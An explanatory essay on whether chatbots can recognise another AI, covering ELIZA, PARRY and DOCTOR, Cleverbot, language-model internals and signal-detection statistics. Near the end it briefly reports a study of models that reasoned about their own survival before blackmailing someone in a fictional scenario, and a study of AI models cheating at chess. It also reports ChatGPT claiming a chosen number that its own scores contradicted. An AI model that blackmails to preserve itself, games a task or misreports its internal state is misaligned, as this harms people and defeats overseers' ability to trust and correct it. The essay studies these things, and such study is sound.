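# Can a language model recognise that it is talking to another AI?

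## What would it mean for a chatbot to recognise another AI?

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language, in writing or by voice. It usually talks with a person, but an operator can connect two chatbots so that each receives the other's output as its input. People have done this with successive generations of chatbots, and in the logs one program sometimes appears to identify the other as a machine. Whether such a remark shows recognition depends on how the program came to produce it.

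In an invented example, program A asks program B what it did at the weekend. B replies that it does not have weekends but would be happy to help plan one. A answers that B must be a bot too.

A's remark is true, and it is a recognition statement, which here means any utterance that says or implies that the interlocutor is an AI. This doesn't show that A recognised anything, because the remark would also have to depend in some way on what B is. Chatbots differ a good deal in what their replies depend on.

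### How three kinds of chatbot produce a reply

The oldest kind of chatbot follows hand-written rules. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) describes a program that scans the typed sentence for keywords, picks the one with the highest rank, and tries the templates attached to it. A template splits the sentence into pieces, and a second rule builds a reply from them. For example, "It seems that you hate me" fits a template for "you" followed later by "me", so the program keeps the words in between and prints "What makes you think I hate you". If it finds no keyword, it can print a generic remark such as "Please go on".

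The rules are in a script, separate from the program. The best-known script, printed in Weizenbaum's appendix, imitates a psychotherapist. It gives the keyword "computer" the high rank of 50 and attaches replies such as "Do computers worry you" and "Why do you mention computers". "Machine" leads to the same list. Given A's remark, this script would reply "What makes you think I am a bot too", because "bot" is not a keyword and "you are" fits a template. "You are a computer too" would produce "Do computers worry you". Both replies look like the reaction of someone who has been found out, but the script would give them no matter who typed the sentence.

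A script writer could just as well add "You are a bot too" to the all-purpose remarks. Program A would then print it to anyone whose message contained no keyword. This is a canned response, a reply that someone stored in advance or the system learned as a habit, and that the system gives regardless of what the interlocutor is.

Other chatbots retrieve a reply that a human once typed. The best-known is Cleverbot, which Rollo Carpenter first put online in 1996 under the name Jabberwacky. According to *Cleverbot Data for Machine Learning* (2016), by Existor, the company behind Cleverbot, the program stores what users type, compares the whole current conversation with stored ones, and returns what a person said at the closest match. At that time it was choosing among 279 million stored interactions. In Live Science's *How the Cleverbot Computer Chats Like a Human*, Carpenter gives the example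 of "how are you?", which tens of thousands of people may have answered, and says the program looks for the answer that best suits the current conversation.

The people whose lines fill that database were typing to Cleverbot, so when one of them wrote "you are a bot", they were right. Years later, the program can send the same sentence to a human or another bot. Reusing people's lines would also explain why Cleverbot may claim to be human, as its App Store listing warns. Still, its replies depend partly on what the other party writes. B's line about having no weekends might match old conversations in which a person answered a similar line with "you are a bot", and in that case B's words would have helped prompt A's remark. Existor wrote that Cleverbot borrows intelligence rather than possessing it, and any recognition in such a reply would likewise be borrowed from the people who wrote the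 original lines.

Current assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which don't store replies. A language model receives a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. Software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. As *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) explains, the model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the text. The numbers in these states are the model's activations. A state can draw on the states at earlier positions but not at later ones, and the next token comes from the state at the last position after the final layer. So if A is a language model, it produced its sentence one token at a time. After "You are a", it computed a probability for "bot" from everything earlier in the text.

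That text has a fixed layout. Special tokens mark where each turn begins and ends and whose turn it is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes them as structural delimiters with no meaning of their own. The template in the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), which covers a model from Google's Gemma family, has four roles (system, user, model and tool) but none for another AI. When an operator connects two assistants in the usual way, each assistant's words appear in the other's transcript as user turns, just as a human customer's words normally would.

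The tags also do not show who wrote a turn. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* notes that developers may write the earlier assistant messages themselves. *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) had models answer a question and then continue under the user's tag, so the same model wrote both sides. It is therefore worth checking that A produced the remark before asking what A meant by it.

A model gets its habits in two stages. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents. In post-training, they turn it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example dialogues and then by rewarding the answers that people or other AIs prefer. Anthropic's *persona selection model* describes the resulting system as writing the lines of a character, the Assistant, and post-training as adjusting how that character responds. A could have learned its remark in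 either stage. Existor reports that millions of people have posted pieces of their Cleverbot conversations online, and such text can easily end up in pretraining data. Post-training commonly teaches a model to describe itself as an AI, which would explain the "too". A language model can therefore give a canned response without having a prewritten sentence stored inside it.

### What a language model carries from one turn to the next

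People who remark "you are a bot too" have often suspected it for a while. Whether a model can build up a suspicion in this way depends on what it keeps between turns. Without an added memory, it keeps only the transcript and what it computes from the transcript. Anthropic tells developers that its interface is stateless by default, so each request has to contain the full conversation so far. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the model mathematically as a function that maps a prompt to an answer and retains nothing between calls.

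Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026), in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It*, examined where a chatbot might keep information that is not in the conversation log. The model's weights, the numbers set in training, are the same for all users and do not change during a conversation. Serving systems keep a cache of intermediate results to save time, but the cache is fully determined by the tokens and the weights, so it adds no information. Many assistants write hidden reasoning before they answer. Some systems delete that reasoning after each turn, while newer Claude models keep it by default. Long-term memory features store facts about the user across chats. Kept reasoning and stored notes do add information, so a log reader should find out whether A had them. Without them, A would need what *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (2025) calls latent state persistence,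 the ability to hold an internal variable over several steps without writing it down.

This limit matters less for recognition than it may seem. Suppose B's first reply produced activations in A that marked B as a machine, but A wrote nothing about it. Because the transcript is still there, the same computation produces that mark again on the next turn. A secret number picked at random could not be recovered from the transcript in this way. A can also lose a conclusion that it reached in hidden reasoning if the system then deletes that reasoning. A would have to reach the conclusion again, and it might not, since the choice of tokens involves chance.

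### Four claims in one remark

Someone who reports that A recognised B may be making any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- *A made a recognition statement.* The log is enough to show this, provided that A wrote the line.
- *A's verdicts vary with what the interlocutor is.* This is detection: a verdict about the interlocutor that would have been different had the interlocutor been of another kind. To show it, someone has to run A with humans as well as with machines.
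- *A state inside A carries the verdict.* To show this, a researcher has to examine A's activations.
- *A can report that state and the grounds for the verdict.* Here the researcher has to compare A's account of itself with what went on inside it.

The opening exchange can satisfy each of these without satisfying the next. If A runs on a script that includes "You are a bot too" as an all-purpose remark, it has made a recognition statement without detecting anything, because it would have said the same to a person who answered the question about the weekend with "gardening, mostly".

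To recognise B as an AI, A has to distinguish B's replies from what a human would have written in B's place. A text chatbot receives only text, so if a human typed B's exact reply, neither A nor any other reader of the log could tell the two apart. Detection therefore has to be measured over many conversations, by comparing how often A labels machines as bots with how often it labels people as bots.

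A could also have a rule to print "You are a bot too" whenever a message contains "happy to help". Assistants probably use that phrase more than people chatting about their weekend do, so A's verdicts would roughly track whether it was talking to an AI. But it would be a stretch to say that anything in A represents the fact that B is a machine, because the program only matches three words and prints five, and nothing it does later depends on the match. A language model might have a similar habit. Deciding what more an internal state must do to count as having found something out requires separate criteria.

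A model's activations can also contain the relevant information without the model reporting it. Laubrock gave German texts by humans and by AIs to six open models, each before and after post-training, and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the kind of author from the models' activations. The probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts the wrong way round. The models were judging texts rather than taking part in conversations, and a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model has reached a verdict. Still, A's activations could similarly have marked B as a machine while A went on chatting about hiking.

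A chatbot can be right that it is talking to another AI and still be wrong about how it could tell. Suppose someone asks A how it knew, and A replies that B's answers came too quickly. Unless the application adds the time to each message, the transcript doesn't show how quickly B replied, so speed cannot have been the reason. A has copied the kind of explanation a person might plausibly give.

A chatbot can report an internal state that it does not have, as one well-documented case shows. Kocakir and Ugurdag asked ChatGPT's voice mode to think of a five-digit number and score guesses at it by saying how many digits were right and in the right place, and how many were right but misplaced. In all five games, the assistant said that it had picked a number, but its scores contradicted one another, starting between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, the first six scores left 73685 as the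 only possible number, yet when the page that chose the guesses offered 73685, the assistant scored it as two digits in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, the assistant named one in four games, each time a number that most of its own scores ruled out. In the other game, it said that it had forgotten. Five games on one account are a small sample, but the transcripts are public and anyone can check the contradictions with arithmetic. If A said "I realised you were a bot at your first message", the claim would deserve the same suspicion as "I have picked a number".

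None of the four claims concerns consciousness, although the word "recognise" can suggest an inner experience. Researchers can test the claims by changing the interlocutor, by recording activations and by replacing them. Laubrock describes the internal states as states of a computer program that a researcher can record, replace and restore. Success or failure at detection does not show whether the system experiences anything while those states change. A spam filter uses an internal score to sort machine-made mail from personal letters, and few people take its accuracy as evidence of experience. Conscious people can also fail to detect a machine. Weizenbaum reported that some of his subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human.

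### Told or inferred, and what there is to infer

In the invented exchange, B's reply gave A some evidence that B was an AI. If the operator had told A in its instructions that it would be talking to another AI, A's remark would only have repeated them. Much the same is true if B introduces itself as an AI, although a human could type that too. A infers that B is an AI only when it concludes this from how B writes or behaves, without being told.

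Experiments differ in how much they tell a model about its partner, sometimes within one paper. *Agent-to-Agent Theory of Mind* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "interlocutor awareness" for a model's capacity to work out who its partner is and what that partner is like. In one part of the study, a model sees only another model's response and has to identify its source. In another, the experimenters disclose the partner's name and measure what changes. Models that had to explain mathematics problems to a weaker model raised its accuracy by up to 10% when they were told its name. This part measured how models use a name they are given. It did not test whether they could tell that they were dealing with an AI, because even in the comparison condition the instructions described the partner as "another agent".

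A chatbot might infer whether its interlocutor is an AI or a human, or it might infer which model it is talking to. "You are a bot too" is a claim of the first kind. Choi and colleagues posed the second as a multiple-choice question about model families, such as GPT or Llama, and noted that a model's identity could also mean its size or exact version. Every option was an AI, so a correct choice does not show that the model could have distinguished the same response from a human one.

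A chatbot might also recognise that its interlocutor is the same model as itself. Researchers usually use the term self-recognition for a model's ability to tell its own output, or that of another copy of itself, from other output. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (2026) turns this into a live interrogation, in which one model may question another agent for as long as it needs and must then decide whether that agent is of its own type. The agent may be a different model instructed to imitate the questioner's type as closely as possible. Here too, the prompt reveals that the interlocutor is an agent, so the model only has to infer whether they are of the same type.

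A model may succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another. It might recognise copies of itself by a familiar phrase but mistake every other model for a human. It might also distinguish assistants from people by the even, obliging tone many of them share, yet be unable to name any of them. The "too" in A's remark puts A and B in the same broad class, and would still be accurate if they were different models from different companies.

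## Did early chatbots ever find out that they were talking to a machine?

People were connecting chatbots to each other by 1972, and some of the logs contain complaints or accusations that make it look as if one program had recognised the other as a machine. Because the programs were simple, we can often trace a line to the rule or stored sentence that produced it.

### PARRY and DOCTOR, 1972

On 18 September 1972, someone at UCLA used the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, to connect two programs. PARRY, at Stanford, imitated a patient with paranoia. DOCTOR, at the research company BBN, was an ELIZA program that played the psychotherapist. Cerf (1973) published the log with a few comments, as *PARRY Encounters the DOCTOR*, to entertain fellow network engineers. Both programs were designed for roughly this kind of conversation, but with a human partner.

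DOCTOR applies ELIZA's templates to PARRY's lines. When PARRY prints "You're entitled to your own opinion", DOCTOR asks what makes PARRY think so, repeating PARRY's words with the pronouns swapped. When DOCTOR finds no keyword, it prints a stock remark, and ELIZA's rules use every remark on the list before repeating one. This version of DOCTOR had five, including "Please go on" and "What does that suggest to you?". They make up 27 of its 63 replies and appear in the same order throughout the conversation, except for one skip.

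A person would soon find DOCTOR's repetition odd, and PARRY did complain about it. A little under halfway through, it printed "You keep asking me the same things, why not change the topic?" Later it complained that it was tired of answering the same questions, and then that DOCTOR was harping on them. Near the end it printed "The way you repeat yourself is getting ridiculous". DOCTOR answered the first three complaints with "In what way?", "What resemblance do you see?" and "What does that similarity suggest to you?". In the original ELIZA script, the keyword "same" leads to a list of replies that begins with these three, so DOCTOR was answering each of these complaints with the next reply on the list.

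So PARRY's complaints were accurate, and they concerned a real symptom of a machine. To see what produced them, one has to look at how PARRY worked. Colby, Weber and Hilf (1971), in *Artificial Paranoia*, gave the program the history of an invented man of 28, a post office clerk who bets on horses. He has beaten up a bookmaker over an unpaid bet and now fears revenge from the underworld. Three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust, run from 0 to 20. When the program finds a threat or an insult in the interviewer's sentence, it raises fear or anger by a fraction of the distance still left to the maximum:

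new value = old value + rise × (20 − old value)

If the rise for an insult were 0.3, one insult would take anger from 0 to 6, and a second immediately afterwards would take it to 10.2. Mistrust goes up whenever fear or anger does. After each exchange, anger normally falls by 1 point, fear by 0.3 and mistrust by only 0.05. Each time an interviewer frightens or angers PARRY, the minimum level of mistrust also rises, so PARRY is always left more distrustful than before.

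PARRY runs a series of checks on each sentence, none of which concerns whether the interviewer is a human or a machine. It looks first for a suggestion that it is mentally ill, then for mentions of the Mafia, then for sensitive subjects such as family and sex. After that it looks for gambling and other topics that lead towards the Mafia, and for remarks about the relationship between interviewer and patient. If it finds none of these, its levels of fear and anger decide what sort of reply it gives.

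In the log, PARRY asked whether DOCTOR had ever thought about the Mafia. DOCTOR's template turned this into "Suppose you ever really thought about the MAFIA", and PARRY printed "Let's talk about something else". In the sample interviews by Colby and colleagues, PARRY gives this reply when an interviewer mentions the Mafia while its fear level is high, so DOCTOR's repetition of PARRY's own word probably triggered the same fear response.

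The first complaint about repetition came on the next turn. *The Central Processes of the Model* (1974), a draft chapter of Colby's book on PARRY, describes what probably caused it. PARRY takes its replies from lists of ready-made sentences and crosses off each one it uses. When the list for some kind of input is empty, PARRY uses a special list, named "Exhaust", of sentences that express a wish to change the topic. When that list is empty too, it ends the conversation. An earlier draft, *The Processes of the Model* (1973), includes a note that it describes the first version of PARRY, so the September 1972 program probably worked in much the same way.

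On this account, PARRY never compared DOCTOR's sentences with one another, and registered repetition only when its own stock of replies ran out. Colby wanted a way of coping with interviewers, specifically psychiatrists, who kept asking the same thing in different words. A persistent psychiatrist would have drawn the same complaints as DOCTOR, and a machine with more varied conversation would have avoided them. PARRY was therefore reacting to DOCTOR's behaviour without judging whether DOCTOR was a machine.

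Despite its complaints, PARRY repeated itself too. It printed "I went to the races" six times, which led Cerf to call it the most persistent and patient paranoid he had ever encountered. PARRY also told DOCTOR, "In my opinion you have a one-track mind". When DOCTOR asked why it thought so, PARRY replied, "I used to go to the track every week". The program had apparently picked out the word "track" and moved on to horse racing, so its reply did not follow up the accusation.

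Some of PARRY's stored lines come closer to a statement of recognition. When its fear level is high and it cannot interpret a statement, it may print "Who are you really?". When its anger level is high and it cannot interpret a question, it may print "Perhaps you are just posing as a doctor", which would have been an accurate description of DOCTOR. Neither line appears in the log of its conversation with DOCTOR, though, and in one of the 1971 sample interviews PARRY printed "Who are you really?" to a human, who typed back "I am really a doctor".

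A later version of PARRY built a model of its interviewer, which Colby (1975) says in *Ten Criticisms of PARRY* included inferences about traits such as competence and helpfulness. That version might have judged DOCTOR to be very incompetent, as it would a bad psychiatrist.

People can also notice a symptom without identifying its cause. Of the first 25 psychiatrists who interviewed PARRY, 23 judged it paranoid, and the other two attributed its poor grasp of language to brain damage. Colby and Hilf reported in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews, Distinguish Human Paranoid Patients…* that neither psychiatrists nor computer scientists could reliably tell PARRY's interviews from those of real patients. Unlike PARRY, these judges had the concept of a machine and could have applied it.

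### ALICE and Jabberwacky in *Discover*

In 2007, the science magazine *Discover* published a conversation between two chatbots, ALICE and Jabberwacky, in which one called the other a machine. Richard Wallace had written ALICE's thousands of replies by hand, and Jabberwacky was the early form of Cleverbot. According to Thompson, in *I Chat, Therefore I Am*, both programs responded only to the last sentence they had received.

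The conversation opens with ALICE asking "Are you alive?" and Jabberwacky answering "Perhaps". ALICE's next line, "Why the uncertain tone?", matches word for word one of the replies to "perhaps" in the 1966 ELIZA script. Two turns later, Jabberwacky suggests that they may both be just ones and zeros in a computer's memory. ALICE asks whether it dreams, and after some discussion of this, Jabberwacky says that it shouldn't flirt with a robot. ALICE remarks that not many people express themselves that way, and Jabberwacky answers "How would you know, machine?"

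The source of Jabberwacky's database is enough to explain its witty remarks about robots, even though everything they imply about ALICE is true. The database came from people who were talking to a chatbot, and such people both tease it about being a machine and flirt with it.

The magazine also steered the subject by starting each stretch of conversation with a question from one bot to the other. The published text does not mark these questions, but where one bot has two turns in a row, the second is presumably a new start. If so, the magazine supplied "Do you think?", "Who created you?", "What is consciousness?" and "Do you think you're alive?", as well as the opening line. A program that looks for human replies to questions like these will find many about robots and computers, so the two bots might never have mentioned machines if the magazine had asked about another subject, such as gardening.

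This makes ALICE's best line, "Do you think we'll ever fool people into thinking we're alive?", hard to interpret. It implies that both speakers are machines, which would be strange for Wallace to have written for human visitors, and it is just the kind of question the magazine was feeding in. ALICE also twice addresses its partner as Jabberwacky. That name must also have come from the set-up, since Jabberwacky never gives it in the published text.

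"How would you know, machine?" does not seem to be a conclusion about ALICE, since Jabberwacky goes on to say that ALICE has a reason to lie because "you're a woman". Jabberwacky is also inconsistent about itself. It says that its mother gave birth to it, then that it is not artificial intelligence but "natural pure genius", then that it has no mother and is a computer, and a little later that it is 53 years old. Each line fits the one before it, but together they belong to many different people.

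At one point Jabberwacky replies that it has no short-term memory and sees only what is in front of it now. This is a fair description of the program, but it did not come from self-examination. An earlier user may well have typed it as a joke.

### Two Cleverbots at Cornell, 2011

The best-known accusation of this kind comes from a video made at Cornell University in August 2011. Steele (2011) recounts in *Chatty robots go viral on YouTube* that Hod Lipson had asked two doctoral students, Igor Labutov and Jason Yosinski, for a demonstration for his artificial intelligence class. The students first let ELIZA talk to itself. They told Boing Boing in *Short interview with creators of Cleverbot avatar video* that it quickly began repeating itself, much as DOCTOR had in 1972. They turned to Cleverbot because its database held things that people actually write. They fed one Cleverbot's output into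 another, started them with "Hi", and added synthetic voices and a male and a female face. The video had more than a million views by the end of the month.

Techdirt's *Pure Awesomeness* (2011) includes a transcript of the decisive passage. After the two avatars exchange greetings, the female one asks whether the male one is good. He says that he is, and that he just said so. She replies that she was the one who said it. "So you are a robot," he says. She says no, her name is Cleverbot. He insists that she is a robot and that her name is Cleverbot, and she gives in, saying "I am a robot".

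Cleverbot's reuse of old lines could account for the accusation. Cleverbot often loses track of who said what, and someone quarrelling with it about this a few years earlier might well have typed "So you are a robot" in exasperation. The program would have stored the line along with what led up to it. When two copies of Cleverbot drifted into a similar quarrel at Cornell, the old accusation would have been a good match, so one copy sent it to the other. The same process would explain why the male avatar also says "I am a unicorn". As Steele puts it, some human apparently once said that.

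In a conversation between two Cleverbots, one told the other "You are a robot". This would have been true whichever of them said it, at any point and for any reason, and there was no human in the conversation to accuse by mistake. A commenter quoted by a reader of Techdirt nonetheless concluded that robots left to talk to each other "instantly identify their own kind".

Another reader of Techdirt posted a chat with Victor, an agent at the sales desk of the software company Adobe. Victor gave a series of polite and slightly irrelevant answers, and the reader wrote "I don't think you are a real person". Victor replied "I'm a real person chatting with you". Victor may have been a program or an employee pasting in prepared sentences, so the reader's accusation could have been wrong, unlike an accusation between the two Cleverbots, which were both programs.

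The students also recorded and posted only part of the conversation. Readers of Boing Boing who tried the same thing with two browser windows got different results. In one run the bots discussed three brothers named Kaj, Asger and Peter. In another they danced until one delivered a palm strike. But a third ended with one bot saying it had enjoyed talking with "a clever AI like you are". People post such snippets because they are funny, so we can't use them to estimate how often Cleverbot calls its partner a machine. The snippets do show that two Cleverbots can talk for a while without the subject coming up.

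The accusation affected the rest of the conversation no more than Jabberwacky's had. The Next Web's *An awesomely weird conversation between two AI "Cleverbots"* (2011) quotes a later line in full as "I am not a robot. I am a unicorn!", and by Steele's account the speaker was the male avatar, which had made the accusation. Lipson found the viewers more interesting than the bots, saying "The reaction is the real story." Some viewers heard sexual tension between the two bots, and others heard a married couple.

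### Was it a coincidence, and was there anything inside to do the finding?

A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site used mostly by programmers, disputed the claim that a bot in a chat log had found out that its partner was an AI. The comment's item number suggests that it was posted in March 2011, five months before the Cornell video, so the log records an earlier conversation, which nobody in the thread identifies. The commenter argued that the bot merely "happens to randomly comment" that the other is a robot, drawing on a stock of non-sequiturs and canned responses. The commenter also argued that such bots have no internal state that would qualify as "having found out something".

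The first objection confuses canned replies with random ones. Colby had already faced a similar objection from critics who thought that PARRY seemed paranoid only because its stored sentences did. His group therefore tested a model that picked its replies at random from such sentences. Psychiatrists rated it at 5.94 on a scale of thought disorder from 0 to 9. PARRY, which chose its replies by rules, scored 3.78, and real patients scored 2.99. Both models used canned sentences, so the way they chose among them clearly mattered. PARRY's complaints to DOCTOR were also stored sentences, but they were not chosen at random. The objection therefore fails, but it is hardly needed, because PARRY never called DOCTOR a machine.

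Jabberwacky's and Cleverbot's remarks were not random either, as both programs chose each line to suit the message they had just received. The commenter presumably meant that the bot would have said the same to a human, which seems very likely for Jabberwacky. The questions about life and consciousness would have led to talk of robots whoever was answering them.

Cleverbot is a harder case. If the reconstruction above is right, a person once called Cleverbot a robot because of how it was behaving, and at Cornell Cleverbot repeated the line to another copy of itself that was behaving the same way. This was more than a coincidence, because the person had detected something and the program reused their reply in a similar situation. It would also have used that reply on a human who got muddled about who had said what. If humans do that less often than Cleverbot does, the program would call machines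 robots somewhat more often than it would call people robots, and the label would then carry a little information. One conversation between two machines can't show whether this is so.

The second objection, that programs of this era had no internal state, is not quite true. Even ELIZA kept its place in each list of replies and stored a few of the user's earlier phrases. In Weizenbaum's sample conversation, it responds to "Bullies" by returning to the user's earlier remark that her boyfriend had made her come. PARRY had a good deal more internal state. Its three numbers lasted from turn to turn, responded to the interlocutor and changed what the program did next. If an interviewer raised PARRY's mistrust early on, that mistrust could still affect its replies half an hour later. This is quite close to what we ordinarily mean by forming an opinion, though PARRY's opinion was not about whether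 the interlocutor was a machine.

Colby's group could easily have added a fourth variable to track suspicion that the interlocutor was a machine. Suppose it rose by a fifth of the remaining distance to 20 each time the interlocutor repeated a sentence exactly. Ignoring any decay between turns, it would have passed 15 at the seventh repetition, which DOCTOR reached with the sixteenth of its 63 replies, well before PARRY's first complaint. Above 15, the program could print "You are a machine" and refuse to tell its story. This would have been a crude detector, and a psychiatrist who kept saying "Go on" would have set it off too. Whether PARRY would then have found out that it was talking to a machine depends on what finding out requires beyond such a counter. The detector could have been built with 1972 technology, but Colby's group was modelling a man who was afraid of gangsters and had no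 reason to make him fear computers as well.

The objection is stronger against the later programs. As Thompson describes them, ALICE and Jabberwacky could not retain a conclusion beyond the next sentence. Cleverbot did use the earlier conversation, but only to find a better match among its stored lines. This method doesn't require the program to work out who it is talking to, because the person who typed the stored line had already done so.

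The objection that a chatbot has nothing inside that could hold a finding depends on the architecture of the time. A language model's activations might hold one, so its remarks can't be dismissed without examining them. The objection that a correct remark was a coincidence still applies to language models. A model may say "So you are a robot" out of habit, and it will be right whenever it is talking to another model.

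## How much does one remark in a chat log show?

To weigh a remark like "you are a bot" as evidence, we need to know how much more often it appears in the program's chats with AIs than in its chats with humans. The hit rate is the share of its chats with AIs that contain such a remark, and the false-alarm rate is the share of its chats with humans that contain one.

### Two invented bots

Suppose Bot X writes "you are a bot" in 10% of its chats with AIs and 8% of its chats with humans. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25 (10% / 8%), so the remark is 1.25 times as likely in a chat with an AI as in a chat with a human.

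How far the remark should change anyone's mind also depends on the prior odds, the odds that the interlocutor was an AI before the bot said anything. If Bot X meets one AI for every four humans, these are 1 to 4, or a probability of 20%. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the remark = prior odds × likelihood ratio

which is 0.25 × 1.25 = 0.31, or a probability of 24%. In 1,000 such chats, Bot X would make the remark to 20 of the 200 AIs and 64 of the 800 humans, so most of the interlocutors it called bots would be people.

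Bot Y makes the same remark in 60% of its chats with AIs and 2% of its chats with humans. This likelihood ratio of 30 raises the same prior odds to 7.5 to 1, or a probability of 88%. In 1,000 chats, Bot Y would call 120 AIs and 16 humans bots. The absence of the remark is also evidence, because it is only 0.41 times as probable with an AI as with a human. The ratio for Bot X is 0.98, so the absence of its remark is almost no evidence either way.

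Someone reading a log of two connected chatbots usually knows, without using Bayes' rule, that both are machines. The likelihood ratio still matters because it measures how much a bot's verdict depends on what it is talking to, and detection requires that dependence. Bot X would be right every time it made the remark to another AI, just as one Cleverbot was right to call the other a robot.

### Sensitivity and criterion

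A bot can have a low hit rate because it can't tell AIs from humans or because it rarely comments on which one it is talking to. Signal detection theory, which radar researchers developed in the early 1950s, distinguishes these two causes. It assumes that each chat gives the judge, here the bot, some amount of evidence that the other party is an AI. The amounts follow a bell curve for chats with AIs and another of equal width for chats with humans. The judge says "AI" whenever the evidence passes a threshold.

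Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them. Both follow from the hit and false-alarm rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so z(50%) is 0 and z(10%) is −1.282. For Bot X, d′ is −1.282 + 1.405, or about 0.12, so the two curves almost coincide. For Bot Y, d′ is 0.253 + 2.054, or about 2.31. Both bots have a positive criterion (1.34 and 0.90), so both lean towards not making the remark.

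Anderson (2015), in *Teaching signal detection theory with pseudoscience*, gives an invented example of how hit rates alone can mislead. A spiritualist and a sceptic listen for faint voices in radio noise. The spiritualist reports a voice in 92% of the clips that contain one, and the sceptic in 58%. But the spiritualist also reports a voice in 48% of the clips that contain only noise, against 9% for the sceptic. The spiritualist's sensitivity (d′) is 1.46 and the sceptic's is 1.54, so the sceptic is slightly better at telling voices from noise.

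The extreme case is a Bot Z that tells everyone "you are a bot". Its hit rate and false-alarm rate are both 100%, so the likelihood ratio is 1. The formula for d′ can't be applied directly, because z(100%) is infinite. The usual remedy, which Laubrock also applies, is to add 0.5 to the number of hits and to the number of false alarms, and 1 to the number of chats of each kind. With 100 chats of each kind, both rates become 100.5/101, d′ is 0, and the criterion is −2.58.

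| Invented bot | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of AI after the remark (20% before) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10% | 8% | 1.25 | 24% | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| Y | 60% | 2% | 30 | 88% | 2.31 | 0.90 |
| Z | 100% | 100% | 1 | 20% | 0 | −2.58 |

A test that includes only AI-written material can't distinguish Bot Z from a perfect detector. *Can AI Recognize Its Own Reflection?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 correctly labelled 96% of texts by two other models as AI-written, and raises the possibility that GPT-4 leaned towards that answer. However, detection became much worse when the writing models were prompted to be deceptive, which counts against this explanation because a judge that always answers "AI" would have scored just as well as before.

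Some current models come close to Bot Z on a different task. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, showed 19 models real photographs and AI-generated portraits. Claude Opus 4.8 identified 96% of the AI portraits, but it called 68% of the photographs AI. Claude Fable 5 identified every AI portrait and wrongly flagged 23% of the photographs, and its d′ of 3.41 was the highest of all.

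A less sensitive judge can give stronger verdicts. GPT-5.6 Sol had a d′ of 3.13, lower than Fable 5's, but it leaned towards answering "real". It flagged 87% of the AI portraits and only one of the 66 photographs. An "AI" verdict from Sol therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 57, compared with about 4.4 for Fable 5, though Sol's figure is rough because it rests on a single false alarm. We need the likelihood ratio to weigh one remark, even though d′ is the measure for comparing how well two programs discriminate.

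### Why the logs people post are a poor sample

Suppose that a bot says "you are a bot" in 1% of its chats, whoever it is talking to. In 1,000 logs of its chats with another chatbot, the remark will turn up about ten times by chance, and the probability that it never turns up is below 1 in 20,000. People post those ten logs and don't share the other 990.

This selection can remove nearly all the evidence in a log. Suppose an unknown bot behaves either like Bot X, which makes the remark in 10% of its chats with an AI, or like Bot Y, which makes it in 60%. If we pick one of the unknown bot's chats with an AI at random and it contains the remark, this favours Bot Y by a factor of 6. But if the bot's owner searched 1,000 chats for the remark, either bot would almost certainly have supplied an example, so the posted log favours neither. Even the randomly picked chat doesn't single out Bot Y, because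 it fits Bot Z better, which makes the remark to an AI every time. A single chat with an AI in which the bot didn't make the remark would rule out Bot Z, but only chats with humans can rule out a bot that makes the remark in 60% of its chats with anyone.

Research on ape language in the 1960s and 1970s had the same problem. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) recalls that the chimpanzee Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan. Her observers noted the most impressive combinations without estimating how often such pairs would occur by chance. The field lost its funding after Herb Terrace recorded every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and counted what Nim signed.

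A person may also have written the striking line in a chatbot log. Moltbook, a forum that opened in January 2026 for AI agents only, became famous for posts in which agents seemed to discover consciousness or start a religion. Agents on the forum normally wake at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a human is prompting them. Using this pattern, Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that none of six viral phenomena began with a clearly autonomous account, and that four traced to accounts with irregular timing. This evidence is indirect, since an agent can post irregularly for other reasons. Li also reports findings by others that a security flaw let humans post as any agent, and that some of the most widely shared screenshots showed posts that had never existed on the site.

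### Testing one remark from start to finish

In the invented exchange above, program B says that it does not have weekends, and program A answers that B must be a bot too. Suppose the operator had told A that it was in a chatbot demonstration and had named B "HelperBot". The operator posts the log as proof that A worked out what B was. An investigator who can still run both programs wants to know whether A did. Her results below are also invented.

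Before she looks at any new chats, she writes down what will count as a recognition statement, how many chats she will run, and which comparison will settle the question. This stops her from deciding afterwards that "you're very organised" was a hint. Summerfield and colleagues raise this problem with a study of AI models cheating at chess. Its definition of a hack included moves that were merely unexpected, which may just have been bad moves.

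A language model picks its words partly by chance, so next she resamples the reply by returning to the point just before A's remark and having A answer 200 times. A calls B a bot in 44 of those replies, or 22%, whereas one in 200 would have made the posted remark a fluke. Some variation remains even at the setting that makes answers most repeatable. When Kim and colleagues reran four of their models with identical prompts, between 1.5% and 12% of the answers changed.

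Resampling can also show whether a remark affects what follows. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied models that wrote out their reasoning before blackmailing someone in a fictional scenario. The researchers regenerated the text 100 times from each sentence. Sentences about the model's own survival had almost no effect on whether it chose blackmail, even though they looked like the motive, and they disappeared after one to four resamplings. Our investigator likewise continues the chat from replies with and without the accusation, and A goes on to plan the weekend in both cases.

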